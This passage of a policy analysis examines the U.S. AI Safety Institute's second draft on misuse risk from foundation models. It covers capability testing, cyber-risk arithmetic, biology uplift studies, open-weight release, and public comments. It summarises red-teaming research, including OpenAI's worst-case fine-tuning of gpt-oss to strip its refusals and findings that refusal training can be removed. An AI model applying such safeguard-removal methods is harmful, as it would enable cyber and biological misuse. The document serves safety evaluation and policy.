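Trade groups and open-source organizations had complained that the first draft placed too much responsibility on the original developer. In the second draft, AISI kept its focus on developers but added a section on other actors.

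| Who | What AISI suggested |
|---|---|
| Companies that supply computing power | Protect weights from intruders, and agree with developers on how much security each model needs |
| Model hosting platforms | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor for and report evidence of it |
| Companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of their own design choices |
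| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service, monitor for misuse, and add safeguards to models that people can use directly on the platform |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test models, review developers' records and help set standards for audits |
| Academics and independent researchers | Develop better safeguards and better ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive threats in classified settings, enforce the law and strengthen society's defenses |
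| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws to companies, incident databases or the police |

The section gives the commenters much of what they had requested, but in little detail. It is less than two pages long and contains no practices or documentation of its own. It says that a company that adapts models should review the developers' objectives, particularly those on safeguards and monitoring, and work out for itself which parts apply.

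### Five ways to classify a test

The first draft gave developers few details about what a test of dangerous capabilities should look like. In Appendix C of the second draft, AISI classified such tests in five ways.

| What AISI classified | The options | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers, with or without tools; a computer; conversation with people; the physical world; a simulation | The model runs code on one computer to try to break into another |
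| Grading | A known correct answer; an expert's judgment using a rubric; an effect on the environment | An expert judges whether the model's instructions are precise enough to be useful |
| Human involvement | The model alone; a person using the model | A person uses the model to find software flaws faster |
| Conclusion drawn | How well the model does the task; how it compares with another model or with people | Two models attempt the same hacking puzzles, to see which would help an attacker more |
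| Closeness to the misuse task | A close match; a safe substitute; one step of the task; a task needing similar skills; an easier task | The model looks for flaws in short pieces of code, which is easier than finding them in real software |

The conclusions a developer can draw depend largely on the last classification. An authorized attempt to break into a real company's computers closely matches the misuse, so success is direct evidence that the model could help a criminal do the same. Fixing a simple flaw in malware is only one step of a longer task, so a failure there is more informative than a success. AISI thought tests distantly related to the misuse were useful only where a large error is acceptable, such as for setting a cautious upper limit on what a model can do.

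Under this classification, Halden's practice programs were an easier task than the real one, and its imitation hospital network was a much closer match. Both tests took place on computers, and Halden graded both by whether the exploit worked. But the model worked alone in both, whereas the threat profile describes criminals using it as an assistant. A gang might help the model when it got stuck, or misunderstand its advice and fail. Halden would need to test people and the model together to find out how people would change the result.

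AISI did not say which combination of tests is enough for a given threat, so Appendix C is more useful for describing a set of tests than for choosing one. Still, the appendix makes it harder to present an easy question-and-answer test as proof that a model is safe.

In the main text, AISI also added better prompts and fine-tuning to the ways testers should try to get the best performance out of a model.

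### The arithmetic of cyber risk

In Appendix E, AISI explained how a developer might estimate the added harm from a capability. It suggested grouping attackers by their motives and sophistication, then looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold each group back. A model can ease these bottlenecks through *automation*, which lets the same attackers carry out more attacks, *attainment*, which helps more of their attacks succeed, and *accessibility*, which lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before.

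For common crimes, AISI suggested starting from the harm that already occurs each year, because nobody can estimate the probability of every individual attack. This baseline includes indirect losses and the cost of defenses as well as stolen money. The developer then estimates how much the model would multiply the baseline.

AISI's example is a model that automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's time. Suppose each attack takes 100 hours, so an attacker can carry out 10 in 1,000 hours. With the model, each takes 80 hours, and the attacker has time for 12.5. The number of attacks therefore rises by a factor of

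1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

If each attack does as much harm as before, the total harm is 1.25 times the baseline. The marginal risk is the increase, 0.25 times the baseline. If the crime had cost $100 million a year, the model would add $25 million a year.

Under the same formula, the number of attacks rises faster as a model takes over more of the work. Automating half of an attacker's time doubles the number, automating 80% multiplies it by five, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. So a developer that thinks its model automates 80% of the work, when it actually automates 90%, will underestimate the added harm by more than half. This matters for AI agents, which AISI expected might carry out entire chains of attack.

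AISI warned that even in the simple case, harm is unlikely to rise in exact proportion to the time saved. Attackers presumably choose the easiest or most profitable targets first, so the extra attacks may succeed less often. If they do half as much damage on average, the model adds $12.5 million in damage instead of $25 million. But faster attacks may attract more criminals. If the number of attackers also rises by 20%, the factor becomes 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.5, and the model adds $50 million. The 25% figure also assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on new attacks.

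For rare disasters, AISI instead recommended multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability. Halden's calculation works this way. Its safeguarded model added about 1.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack costing over $100 million, so the expected added loss is at least $1.6 million a year.

Murray and colleagues have since applied an approach similar to AISI's to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does. They first made these estimates for attackers who made little or no use of AI, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers used a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to combine such estimates by drawing many random samples from the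 range each expert considers plausible. This produces a range of possible harms, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across them. This gives some support to AISI's decision to consider automation, attainment and accessibility together. But the nine human experts, who gave estimates for only one scenario, disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, and they tended to predict less added risk than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline also differs from AISI's, because they estimated what AI in general adds to crime, whereas a developer following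 AISI would estimate what one new model adds to a world that already has AI.

Appendix E also covers hacking competitions known as "capture the flag," in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI recommended them mainly for comparing models, because the puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software and always have a solution. If a new model does worse on them than publicly available models, it is probably not much better at finding real flaws. AISI also suggested recording how much computing power each model used, since a model can often do better with more attempts. This partly addresses the Princeton researchers' warning that attackers could get similar results by running an older model many times.

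### Chemical and biological misuse

Testers can safely let a model attack an isolated computer network, but they can't let anyone make a weapon. AISI therefore relied more on experts, substitutes and comparisons in Appendix D. It also expected developers to work with government agencies, which know more about who might attempt an attack.

AISI distinguished governments, which may have specialized facilities and many scientists, from three kinds of non-state actor: organized violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. It then described three kinds of barrier a model might lower.

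*Technical* barriers are a lack of scientific skills, including the practical ones people usually learn by working in a laboratory. *Operational* barriers include the need for money, equipment and time, and suppliers' checks on customers. *Motivational* barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult and the fear of being caught. A model can't supply a laboratory, but it may make a complicated project seem manageable. Lowering one barrier may make little difference if the others remain, so AISI wanted developers to consider them together.

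Developers can test a model with automated questions, set it longer tasks, or have specialists question it and judge its answers. AISI considered uplift studies more reliable evidence of what people could really do. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without, and the difference between them is the uplift. AISI gave advice on how to make the comparison fair:

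- The participants should have about as much expertise as the actors in the threat profile, and time to learn to use the model.
- The groups should not be able to share information.
- There should be enough participants to rule out an increase large enough to worry about.
- Researchers should measure speed and confidence as well as success, and look closely at the best performers, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people.

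Laboratory studies of this kind are expensive, so AISI suggested using proxy models instead. Suppose researchers have already measured how much model A helps people in a laboratory. If model B does significantly worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, its developer might conclude, without running a new study, that B's risk is manageable. AISI thought this would be particularly valuable for organizations with limited resources.

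AISI suggested that developers publish their general methods but consider sharing detailed scenarios, risk estimates and newly discovered dangers only with a limited group. The Frontier Model Forum had asked for more guidance on this.

### What later tests found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study much like the one AISI had described. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

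Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. Yet the same kind of model outperforms experts on many biology benchmarks. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped the participants who used it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount, and got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues would have missed that progress if they had counted only finished projects, which AISI had warned against. When they pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even with 153 participants over eight weeks, they could not rule out that AI doubled the chance of success.

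Tests on computers produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The participants and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer with only the computer results could easily have expected a large effect in the laboratory too.

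These findings weaken the case for judging a new model by older ones, though neither study tested that method directly. The most cautious use of the method still makes sense. If a strong model gave novices little help in a laboratory, a model that is worse at nearly everything probably gives little help too. But the developer of a leading model has to infer a stronger model's effect from trials of weaker ones. If its new model scores 20 points higher on a biology benchmark than the models in the trial, nobody can say whether the completion rate would stay near 5% or rise to 30%, because high scores did not bring high success rates in 2025.

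Benchmarks also can't show which of two models is more dangerous when both answer almost every question correctly. AISI knew in January 2025 that leading models already matched experts on many of the easier tests.

Timing is also a problem. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. AISI had mentioned yearly laboratory studies as an example, but developers release major models more than once a year. By the time researchers have properly measured a proxy, it is likely to be a poor match for the newest model. They can still use it to judge much less capable models.

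A control group without AI is also out of date for measuring a new model's marginal risk, because an attacker in 2026 can already use older models. AISI had suggested comparing a model with current resources such as the internet, and Hong and colleagues blocked their control group from using AI, which was the right design for finding out whether AI helps novices at all. A study of one new model's marginal risk should give the control group older models. The difference between the groups would then probably be smaller and harder to detect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need over 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

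## January 2025: what the second draft asked of developers who release weights

In announcing the second draft, NIST wrote that the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) had revised it for "proportional application to and usefulness for open model developers." This could mean asking less of developers whose models pose little danger, or replacing advice open developers can't follow with advice they can. AISI did a little of both, but mostly deleted wording.

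In the first draft's objectives and practices, AISI referred in five places to weights that attackers or the public might hold. In the same part of the second draft, the word "weights" appears only in the advice on theft. AISI moved its remaining discussion of publishing weights to the appendices.

### The old and new wording

| Subject | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
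| When to increase access (Objective 5) | Only when the developer has adequately managed the risk; "releasing its weights" is an example | Decide according to how well the available safeguards work; no mention of weights |
| Effect of a release (5.1.2, now 5.2.1) | Sharing weights can significantly limit monitoring and response | Consider how many people would get access, and how much access |
| Testing for the worst case (4.1.6, now 4.1.4) | Assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools | Get the best performance through prompts, software, fine-tuning or other means |
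| Monitoring (6.1.6) | If attackers can run the model themselves, consider other mechanisms, which AISI didn't name | Track incidents with cloud providers, companies that adapt models, researchers, police and others |
| Learning from misuse (6.2.3) | If access is hard to reduce, as with public weights, plan how misuse will inform later decisions | Plan this for every model, especially if reducing access may be impossible |
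| Risk the developer can't manage (5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Last resort (Appendix B) | Change the plan, or "not develop the model at all" | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
| Publishing weights (Appendix B) | Consider when wide release is appropriate | Release the model in stages, and consider starting with an API |
| Misuse of published weights (Appendix B) | No specific advice | Keep a feedback channel, and work with hosting platforms against versions meant for misuse |

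The monitoring advice in the second draft is better than in the first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had originally told developers who release weights to find another approach without suggesting one, and it now named people they could ask. But these people can report only what they notice, and the police may not know which model a criminal used.

AISI also removed the clearest explanation of why publishing weights is different. The practices in the second draft no longer mention that publishing weights limits monitoring and response. The warning that options to withdraw a model are "severely limited" after release remains, but only in Appendix B.

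AISI also removed two passages that favored open developers. It deleted the first draft's endnote on the benefits of access to weights, although Jung had complained that AISI had written too little about them. It also replaced the general advice to weigh a model's benefits against its misuse risks with advice to consider the costs and benefits of each planned safeguard. Withholding the weights is a safeguard, so a developer could count the lost research as a cost, but AISI didn't mention this.

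Removing "canceled" and keeping "delayed" has an odd effect on open models. Suppose Halden postpones publishing its weights because they would add too much risk. A year later, another company publishes a model that is nearly as good at hacking. The marginal risk of Halden's model is now small, so Halden can end the delay even though its model is as dangerous as before.

### What an open developer can do

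Suppose Halden starts again with a new model and plans from the start to publish the weights. The second draft recommends steps for Halden to take at each stage.

In the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute said that developers need detailed threat profiles mainly for models that may advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. For other models, they can typically use simpler methods, such as comparison with a proxy model. This keeps the work proportionate to the risk, so a university laboratory whose model is well behind those already available would have much less to do.

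Halden has to choose its proxy model carefully, though. If criminals have rarely misused a similar hosted model, the reason may be its owner's filters and account bans, which Halden's published model won't have. Another open-weight model is a closer match, but nobody can see what most of its users do with it.

AISI suggested filtering some material on viruses and toxins out of the training data, but described three problems with this. Filtering can get in the way of legitimate researchers. A model may still be able to do a dangerous task using what it learned about related ones. An attacker who steals the weights can also train the model on the missing material. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download them instead.

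Filtering would probably do little for Halden, because programmers need to find flaws in software to fix them. AISI didn't suggest filtering in the appendix on cyber misuse.

AISI repeated the first draft's single line asking developers to train models to resist later fine-tuning. It also gave more examples of "unlearning," which means trying to remove harmful knowledge from a model. It didn't explain how to choose between these methods or tell whether they had worked.

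Halden should test the model as an attacker would use it, by fine-tuning it and connecting it to hacking tools, both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards matter most, since attackers will probably remove the safeguards. AISI also told developers to consider whether they could quickly fix a flaw that somebody discloses. Halden can fix a flaw in its next version, but not in the copies people already have.

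AISI suggested releasing a model in stages, offering it through an API to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. For models very good at hacking, it suggested giving defenders access first so that they can find and fix flaws. It warned that organizations are slow to install patches and that many old systems can no longer receive them.

Suppose Halden gives its model to the maker of the hospitals' remote-access software for six months before publishing the weights. The maker fixes 80% of the flaws the model can exploit, and half of the hospitals install the fixes. That closes 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of the openings and leaves 60%. If the gangs' chance of causing a disaster falls in the same proportion, publishing the weights would add about 13 percentage points of yearly risk instead of 21. To meet its old limit of 2 points, Halden would need to close more than 90% of the openings.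 A head start helps defenders, but six months may be far too short.

AISI suggested that developers, however they release a model, read forums, news reports and cybersecurity advisories for signs of misuse after publication. This is the most practical substitute for the logs that developers who release weights don't have, but AISI put it near the end of the cyber appendix. AISI also extended practice 6.3, which had covered reports from staff, to reports from the public.

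Halden can strengthen protections outside the model by continuing to work with software makers after it publishes the weights. A developer worried about biological weapons could work with companies that make DNA to order, which can screen customers and refuse suspicious requests, and with laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. These protections suit open models particularly well because they don't depend on which model the attacker used or whether its safeguards were intact. But the developer can't put them in place by itself.

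### What an open developer still can't do

None of these steps lets Halden recall its model, ban a user who runs a private copy, or patch every copy in circulation.

AISI kept rollback and limits on users in its list of example safeguards without marking them as unavailable to open developers. In the biological appendix, it said that "basic API restrictions and user verification systems" could manage many of the risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors. But those actors can download an open-weight model without verifying their identity, so its developer has to rely much more on safeguards it builds into the model before release, and on testing whether they work.

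### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The fullest public test of this kind came seven months after the second draft, when OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss models. The company tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

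For the experiment, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialized data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played that attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model further to stop it from refusing harmful requests, and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

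After further training, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it wouldn't answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A developer that tested only the version it released could have reported a perfect safety result on this test, even though an attacker could fine-tune the model to score above that baseline.

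The other biology results were less alarming. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level. The fine-tuned model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training for that skill. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

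The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the attacker gained nothing by removing its refusals. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

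An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought this many attempts would deter an attacker who wanted to avoid notice on a live system, but might be feasible for well-funded attackers working in private. Halden's gangs could look for flaws in their own copy of the hospital software, so they would have little reason to stop after one attempt.

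OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights. This was a reasonable decision given the evidence it had. The experiment is a good example of how a developer can apply AISI's advice on fine-tuning and marginal risk, and it gave OpenAI much better evidence than a test of refusals would have.

The study was limited by its simple tools and fairly small training dataset, which contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. A better-organized system of agents might have done more. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Overstating this marginal risk is safer than understating it, but they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do.

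Few developers could repeat the experiment at that scale, and Paskov and colleagues' review of open-weight models suggests that most do far less.

The biggest problem is still that small marginal risks can add up over many releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points higher on a biology test than the previous best open model, the best public score rises by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and said developers should also consider absolute risk.

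OpenAI's open models may not stay below its High capability level in biology for much longer. In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Does filtering the training data work?

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data by reusing an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them biology tests. The two did about equally well, so halving those datasets had no substantial effect.

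That isn't very surprising, because a model that reads about a laboratory technique 50 times instead of 100 may still learn it. The comparison is evidence about halving a dataset, and much weaker evidence about removing dangerous material altogether.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested thorough removal of text related to biological threats from training data. They used a multi-stage filter and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such text. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. Their resistance was over ten times better than that of existing safeguards added after the main training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

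This is the most encouraging result for developers who release weights, because the protection is in the weights and so is part of every copy. It is also what one would expect, since an attacker can disable a model's refusals fairly quickly but has to teach it a missing subject from the beginning.

There are two reasons for caution. The models were small, with fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in AISI's definition, and a larger model might be better at working out what the filter had removed. More importantly, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology model's improvement to web browsing and the removal of refusals. A filtered model with a browser could therefore find much of the information removed from its training data, if that information is online.

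Filtering is probably most useful against unskilled attackers and for information that is hard to find. It can't do much about a general skill such as programming, so Halden would still have to rely on testing and on fixes to the hospitals' software.

### Resistance to fine-tuning, and watching what people do

The evidence on training that resists fine-tuning is weaker. Ordinary refusal training failed against OpenAI's simulated attacker, and Wallace and colleagues cited earlier research in which people removed the safeguards of other open models. They wrote that developers would probably still need to develop methods that stop users from tuning a model toward certain tasks. Until someone shows that such a method withstands a determined attacker, a developer who releases weights should assume that the model's refusals can be removed.

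Monitoring for misuse after release is difficult for a different reason. Wallace and colleagues noted that people had published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so hosting platforms can find some altered copies. But AISI asked developers to act against versions intended to increase misuse, and a platform can't easily infer that intent from missing refusals, because researchers need such versions too. AISI also recommended giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

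Casper and colleagues described better methods of tracing copies, which would help a platform recognize a renamed model but not decide whether to remove it. A developer may learn about the misuse of private copies only through reports from victims, researchers or the police.

### Which requests AISI granted

Of the 23 changes that commenters requested most prominently in the first round, AISI made seven in full and eight in part, and did not make the other eight. Some of these changes could reasonably be classified differently.

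| Requested change | Granted? | What AISI did |
|---|---|---|
| Name marginal risk and say where it applies | Yes | Put it in the scope and the risk assessment |
| Clarify the advice on theft for open models | Yes | Added "if necessary" to the heading and limited the objective to access the developer hasn't authorized |
| Suggest ways for open developers to learn about misuse | Yes | Added feedback channels, work with platforms and public reports |
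| Set out what other companies should do | Yes | Added a short section on their roles |
| Help likely targets defend themselves | Yes | Added protections outside the model and early access for defenders |
| Organize the advice by stage | Yes | Added a diagram that matches objectives to stages |
| Say more about the dangers of publishing test details | Yes | Listed what to publish and what to consider sharing narrowly |
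| Adapt the advice for open models | Partly | Added a few lines, but no separate guidance |
| Prefer an API for powerful models | Partly | Suggested an API as a first stage before publishing weights |
| Scale the practices to the developer or model | Partly | Allowed for size and resources, and for simpler assessment of some models |
| Say which practices are not yet reliable | Partly | Gave general warnings and a few specific ones |
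| Document how developers weigh risks, costs and benefits | Partly | Asked for the criteria behind their choice of safeguards |
| Add capability thresholds, red lines and safety cases | Partly | Matched capabilities to safeguards and asked for evidence that these are adequate |
| Address AI agents | Partly | Covered agents in hacking tests, but not how to monitor them |
| Say who should receive each document | Partly | Suggested restricting some sensitive details to national security authorities |
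| Give more weight to the benefits of open models | No | Deleted the endnote on them |
| Advise on safeguards that resist fine-tuning | No | Repeated the same line |
| Advise against publishing models more capable than all others | No | Set no such limit |
| Have developers give deployers safety guides and tools | No | Kept the existing advice to share safety steps, without adding tools |
| Subject risk thresholds to outside review | No | Removed the practice of setting thresholds |
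| Expand the advice on responding to misuse or withdrawing a model | No | Dropped restricting access as an example of a response |
| Bring bias and discrimination into scope | No | Left them out |
| Add privacy and data security throughout | No | Made only scattered references to privacy |

The AI Alliance had good reason to say that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft met its requests for consideration of marginal risk, roles for other companies, clearer advice on theft and feedback channels for open developers. Groups that wanted stricter limits on weights got much less. MIRI had wanted developers of powerful models to prefer an API to publishing the weights, but AISI treated the API as a step toward publishing them. AISI also did not adopt the limit that GovAI researchers proposed for the most capable models. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally no better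 than o3 at the tasks OpenAI tested, which suggests that such a limit need not rule out every strong open model.

Jung had proposed two documents, one for open models and one for closed, or at least amendments saying which practices apply to which. AISI could have made those amendments in a page, advising developers of open models to concentrate on filtering, worst-case tests and outside protections, and not to rely on rollback or account bans. Instead, each developer still has to work this out from the list of practices.

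AISI didn't adopt the "aspirational" label that SIIA had proposed for unproven practices. It also dropped the word from its definition of an objective, which changed from "an aspirational outcome" in the first draft to "a target outcome" in the second. Appendix B still lists training that resists fine-tuning beside ordinary refusal training. AISI warns there that some methods work much better than others but doesn't say which.

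## March 2025: public comments on the second draft

The second comment period closed on March 15, 2025, after the administration had changed. At least five research and policy groups published their comments or a summary of them, and all five broadly welcomed the revision. None of the five is a company that builds large models, a trade group or an open-model project, so the published comments don't show what open-model developers thought of the revision. Developers may have sent NIST comments that they didn't publish. The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of the recommendations it made on the first draft, but it didn't say whether the remaining burdens were acceptable.

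### Open release

None of the five groups said that the draft was too hard on developers who publish weights, or too soft. The Center for AI Policy came closest to the subject when it asked for an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) had suggested a few, such as starting with an API, but hadn't explained what each would let a developer do about misuse. For Halden, such an appendix might look like this:

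| Who gets access | What Halden could still do about misuse |
|---|---|
| A few vetted software makers, through an API | Read the requests, close accounts and withdraw the model |
| Anyone, through an API | The same, but with far more users to watch |
| Anyone, through an API that allows fine-tuning | The same, and check customers' training data, though fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals |
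| Selected laboratories, which receive the weights under contract | Enforce the contract, without being sure of recovering every copy |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Publish a better version and help defenders |

AISI didn't specifically discuss giving a model's weights to selected laboratories. Doing so would let researchers study the model's internals without making it public, although a single leak could make the weights available to anyone.

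In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked AISI to flag which practices are especially relevant, or less applicable, to biological models. Jung had made a similar request for open models in the first round, and AISI had not done this for either kind of model. His objection therefore still applied to the second draft, even though no open-model developer publicly repeated it. AISI also still hadn't said which practices a small developer could skip, or how to make safeguards resist fine-tuning. The complaint about monitoring was now somewhat weaker, because AISI had suggested ways to learn about misuse without server logs.

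CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* called the revision "a marked improvement" and praised the new advice for other companies in the supply chain. It asked AISI to go further and encourage hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk. A good template could save a volunteer project a lot of work, but a platform that refused to list models without this documentation would add to the burden that open-source groups had complained about.

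CDT also welcomed what it saw as more guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. That is a generous reading, since AISI had removed the first draft's direct advice on this. AISI still accepted that greater expected benefits could change a developer's tolerance for risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) argues that following the guidance could pay for itself through possible returns such as fewer lawsuits, easier recruitment and a better chance of winning government contracts. It cites a report by the consultancy Bain, which found that organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from AI of those without one. This comparison doesn't show that the safety work caused the profits, because better-run companies may be better at both safety and making money from AI. The argument also has little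 relevance to a volunteer project that has no profits or government contracts.

### Small increases that add up

Many first-round commenters had wanted AISI to mention marginal risk explicitly, and none of the five groups objected once it did. But the gpt-oss researchers later warned about small increases in risk that add up over many releases, and their warning applies directly to the second draft.

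Suppose a type of cybercrime costs $100 million a year, and ten developers in turn publish models that each raise the cost by 10%. The first model adds $10 million a year and the tenth adds about $24 million. If every developer has a limit of $25 million in added harm, all ten can publish. By then the yearly cost is

$100 million × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $259 million.

Nobody has broken a limit, but the crime now costs more than two and a half times as much.

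The argument for marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own release. If the tenth developer keeps its weights private, criminals still have the other nine models and the crime still costs about $236 million. The developer's decision affects only the last $24 million, so it should compare that amount with the benefits of publishing.

Measuring every model against the original $100 million would prevent the total from creeping up. With the same limit of $25 million, the first two developers could publish, because together they would add $21 million. The third could not, because its model would bring the increase to about $33 million, even though that model alone would add only about $12 million. The rule would therefore mainly reward whoever publishes first. The old baseline would also become misleading as defenses improved or criminals changed their methods.

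Marginal risk is a good way to judge one release, but a bad way to decide how much risk society should accept from all releases combined, so somebody has to look at the total as well. AISI's cyber appendix has developers estimate the existing harm before estimating what their model would add. If developers published both numbers, outsiders could see the baseline rising. AISI also told developers to update their risk assessments when society becomes more or less vulnerable, but it didn't ask anyone to add up the increases or suggest what should happen when the total gets too high.

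The problem is worse for open-weight models because they stay in the baseline as long as people find them useful, while a hosted model leaves it when its owner shuts it down.

The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between open and closed release. In the first round, Abbate and Lekas suggested on behalf of SIIA that marginal risk be used to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones. That works if the developer's baseline includes only the help criminals can get, as AISI's reference to tools "already available to threat actors" implies. A powerful hosted model that blocks most criminals shouldn't be included as if anyone could use it freely.

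### Comparisons with poorly tested models

A developer can test a new model more cheaply by comparing it with an older one, but the result may be wrong if nobody tested the older model properly. None of the five groups discussed this problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported such comparisons because they could replace dangerous laboratory work.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute included some protection against bad comparisons. It recommended that developers use well-studied proxy models and allow for unreliable or incomplete tests when estimating their uncertainty. A developer that picked an untested model and declared its own model no worse would not be following this advice.

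But a well-tested proxy may not exist, particularly among open-weight models, given how few of them met Paskov and colleagues' testing standards.

Poor testing can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate a model's risk. Suppose an older open-weight model writes a working exploit in 5% of trials, but would do so in 40% if fine-tuned for hacking. Halden trains a new model that scores about the same on a quiz. If Halden relies on the published 5% figure, it will probably think its new model is much safer than it is.

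Now suppose Halden tests its new model thoroughly and gets a success rate of 60%. That is 55 percentage points above the published figure, but only 20 points above what criminals could really get from the old model. The same bad test now makes Halden's marginal risk look too large.

Halden can avoid both mistakes by downloading the old model and testing it the same way as its own. Because the weights are open, Halden doesn't need the old model's developer to cooperate. AISI suggested additional tests where developers have too little information about how proxy models perform in the real world. The extra work removes some of the savings that made the comparison attractive.

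### The biological and cyber appendices

The two groups with the most biological expertise liked the new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. EBRC (2025), a nonprofit that represents engineering-biology researchers, called it "reasonable and thorough" and suggested only one change. The appendix ends with a table of seven kinds of task, from combining scientific knowledge to evading biosecurity controls. EBRC wanted AISI to match each kind with suitable tests, or say where the field still needed them.

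AISI had described several types of test earlier in the appendix, so a developer with biologists on its staff could choose which type to use for each capability. It might have experts grade a model's literature reviews, and run a study with novices to see whether the model helps them in a laboratory. A developer without biologists would find this choice much harder. Listing the missing tests might be more useful in the long run than recommending existing ones, because models had already caught up with experts on many of the easier tests.

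The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more changes. Its most useful proposal was to measure how well safeguards work by giving participants in an uplift study versions of the same model with different protections. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a harmless stand-in task using only the internet, 25% succeed with an unprotected model, and 12% succeed with a protected one. The safeguards would have reduced the model's improvement over the internet alone from 15 percentage points to 2.

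AISI already wanted evidence that a safeguard works before a developer relies on it, and suggested testing models with and without safeguards. The center's design would also show how much a safeguard reduces the help people get, which is more relevant to a risk assessment. But it would require a third group of participants, making an expensive study more expensive. For models with published weights, the result without safeguards would often be the relevant one.

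The center also wanted AISI to link protective measures to levels of risk. The appendix partly does this, with fairly specific advice that applies only to companies that run an API. For abilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, AISI suggested basic identity checks and monitoring. For more dangerous abilities that are still useful to scientists, it suggested also checking a user's institution, and for abilities with almost no legitimate use, very restricted access.

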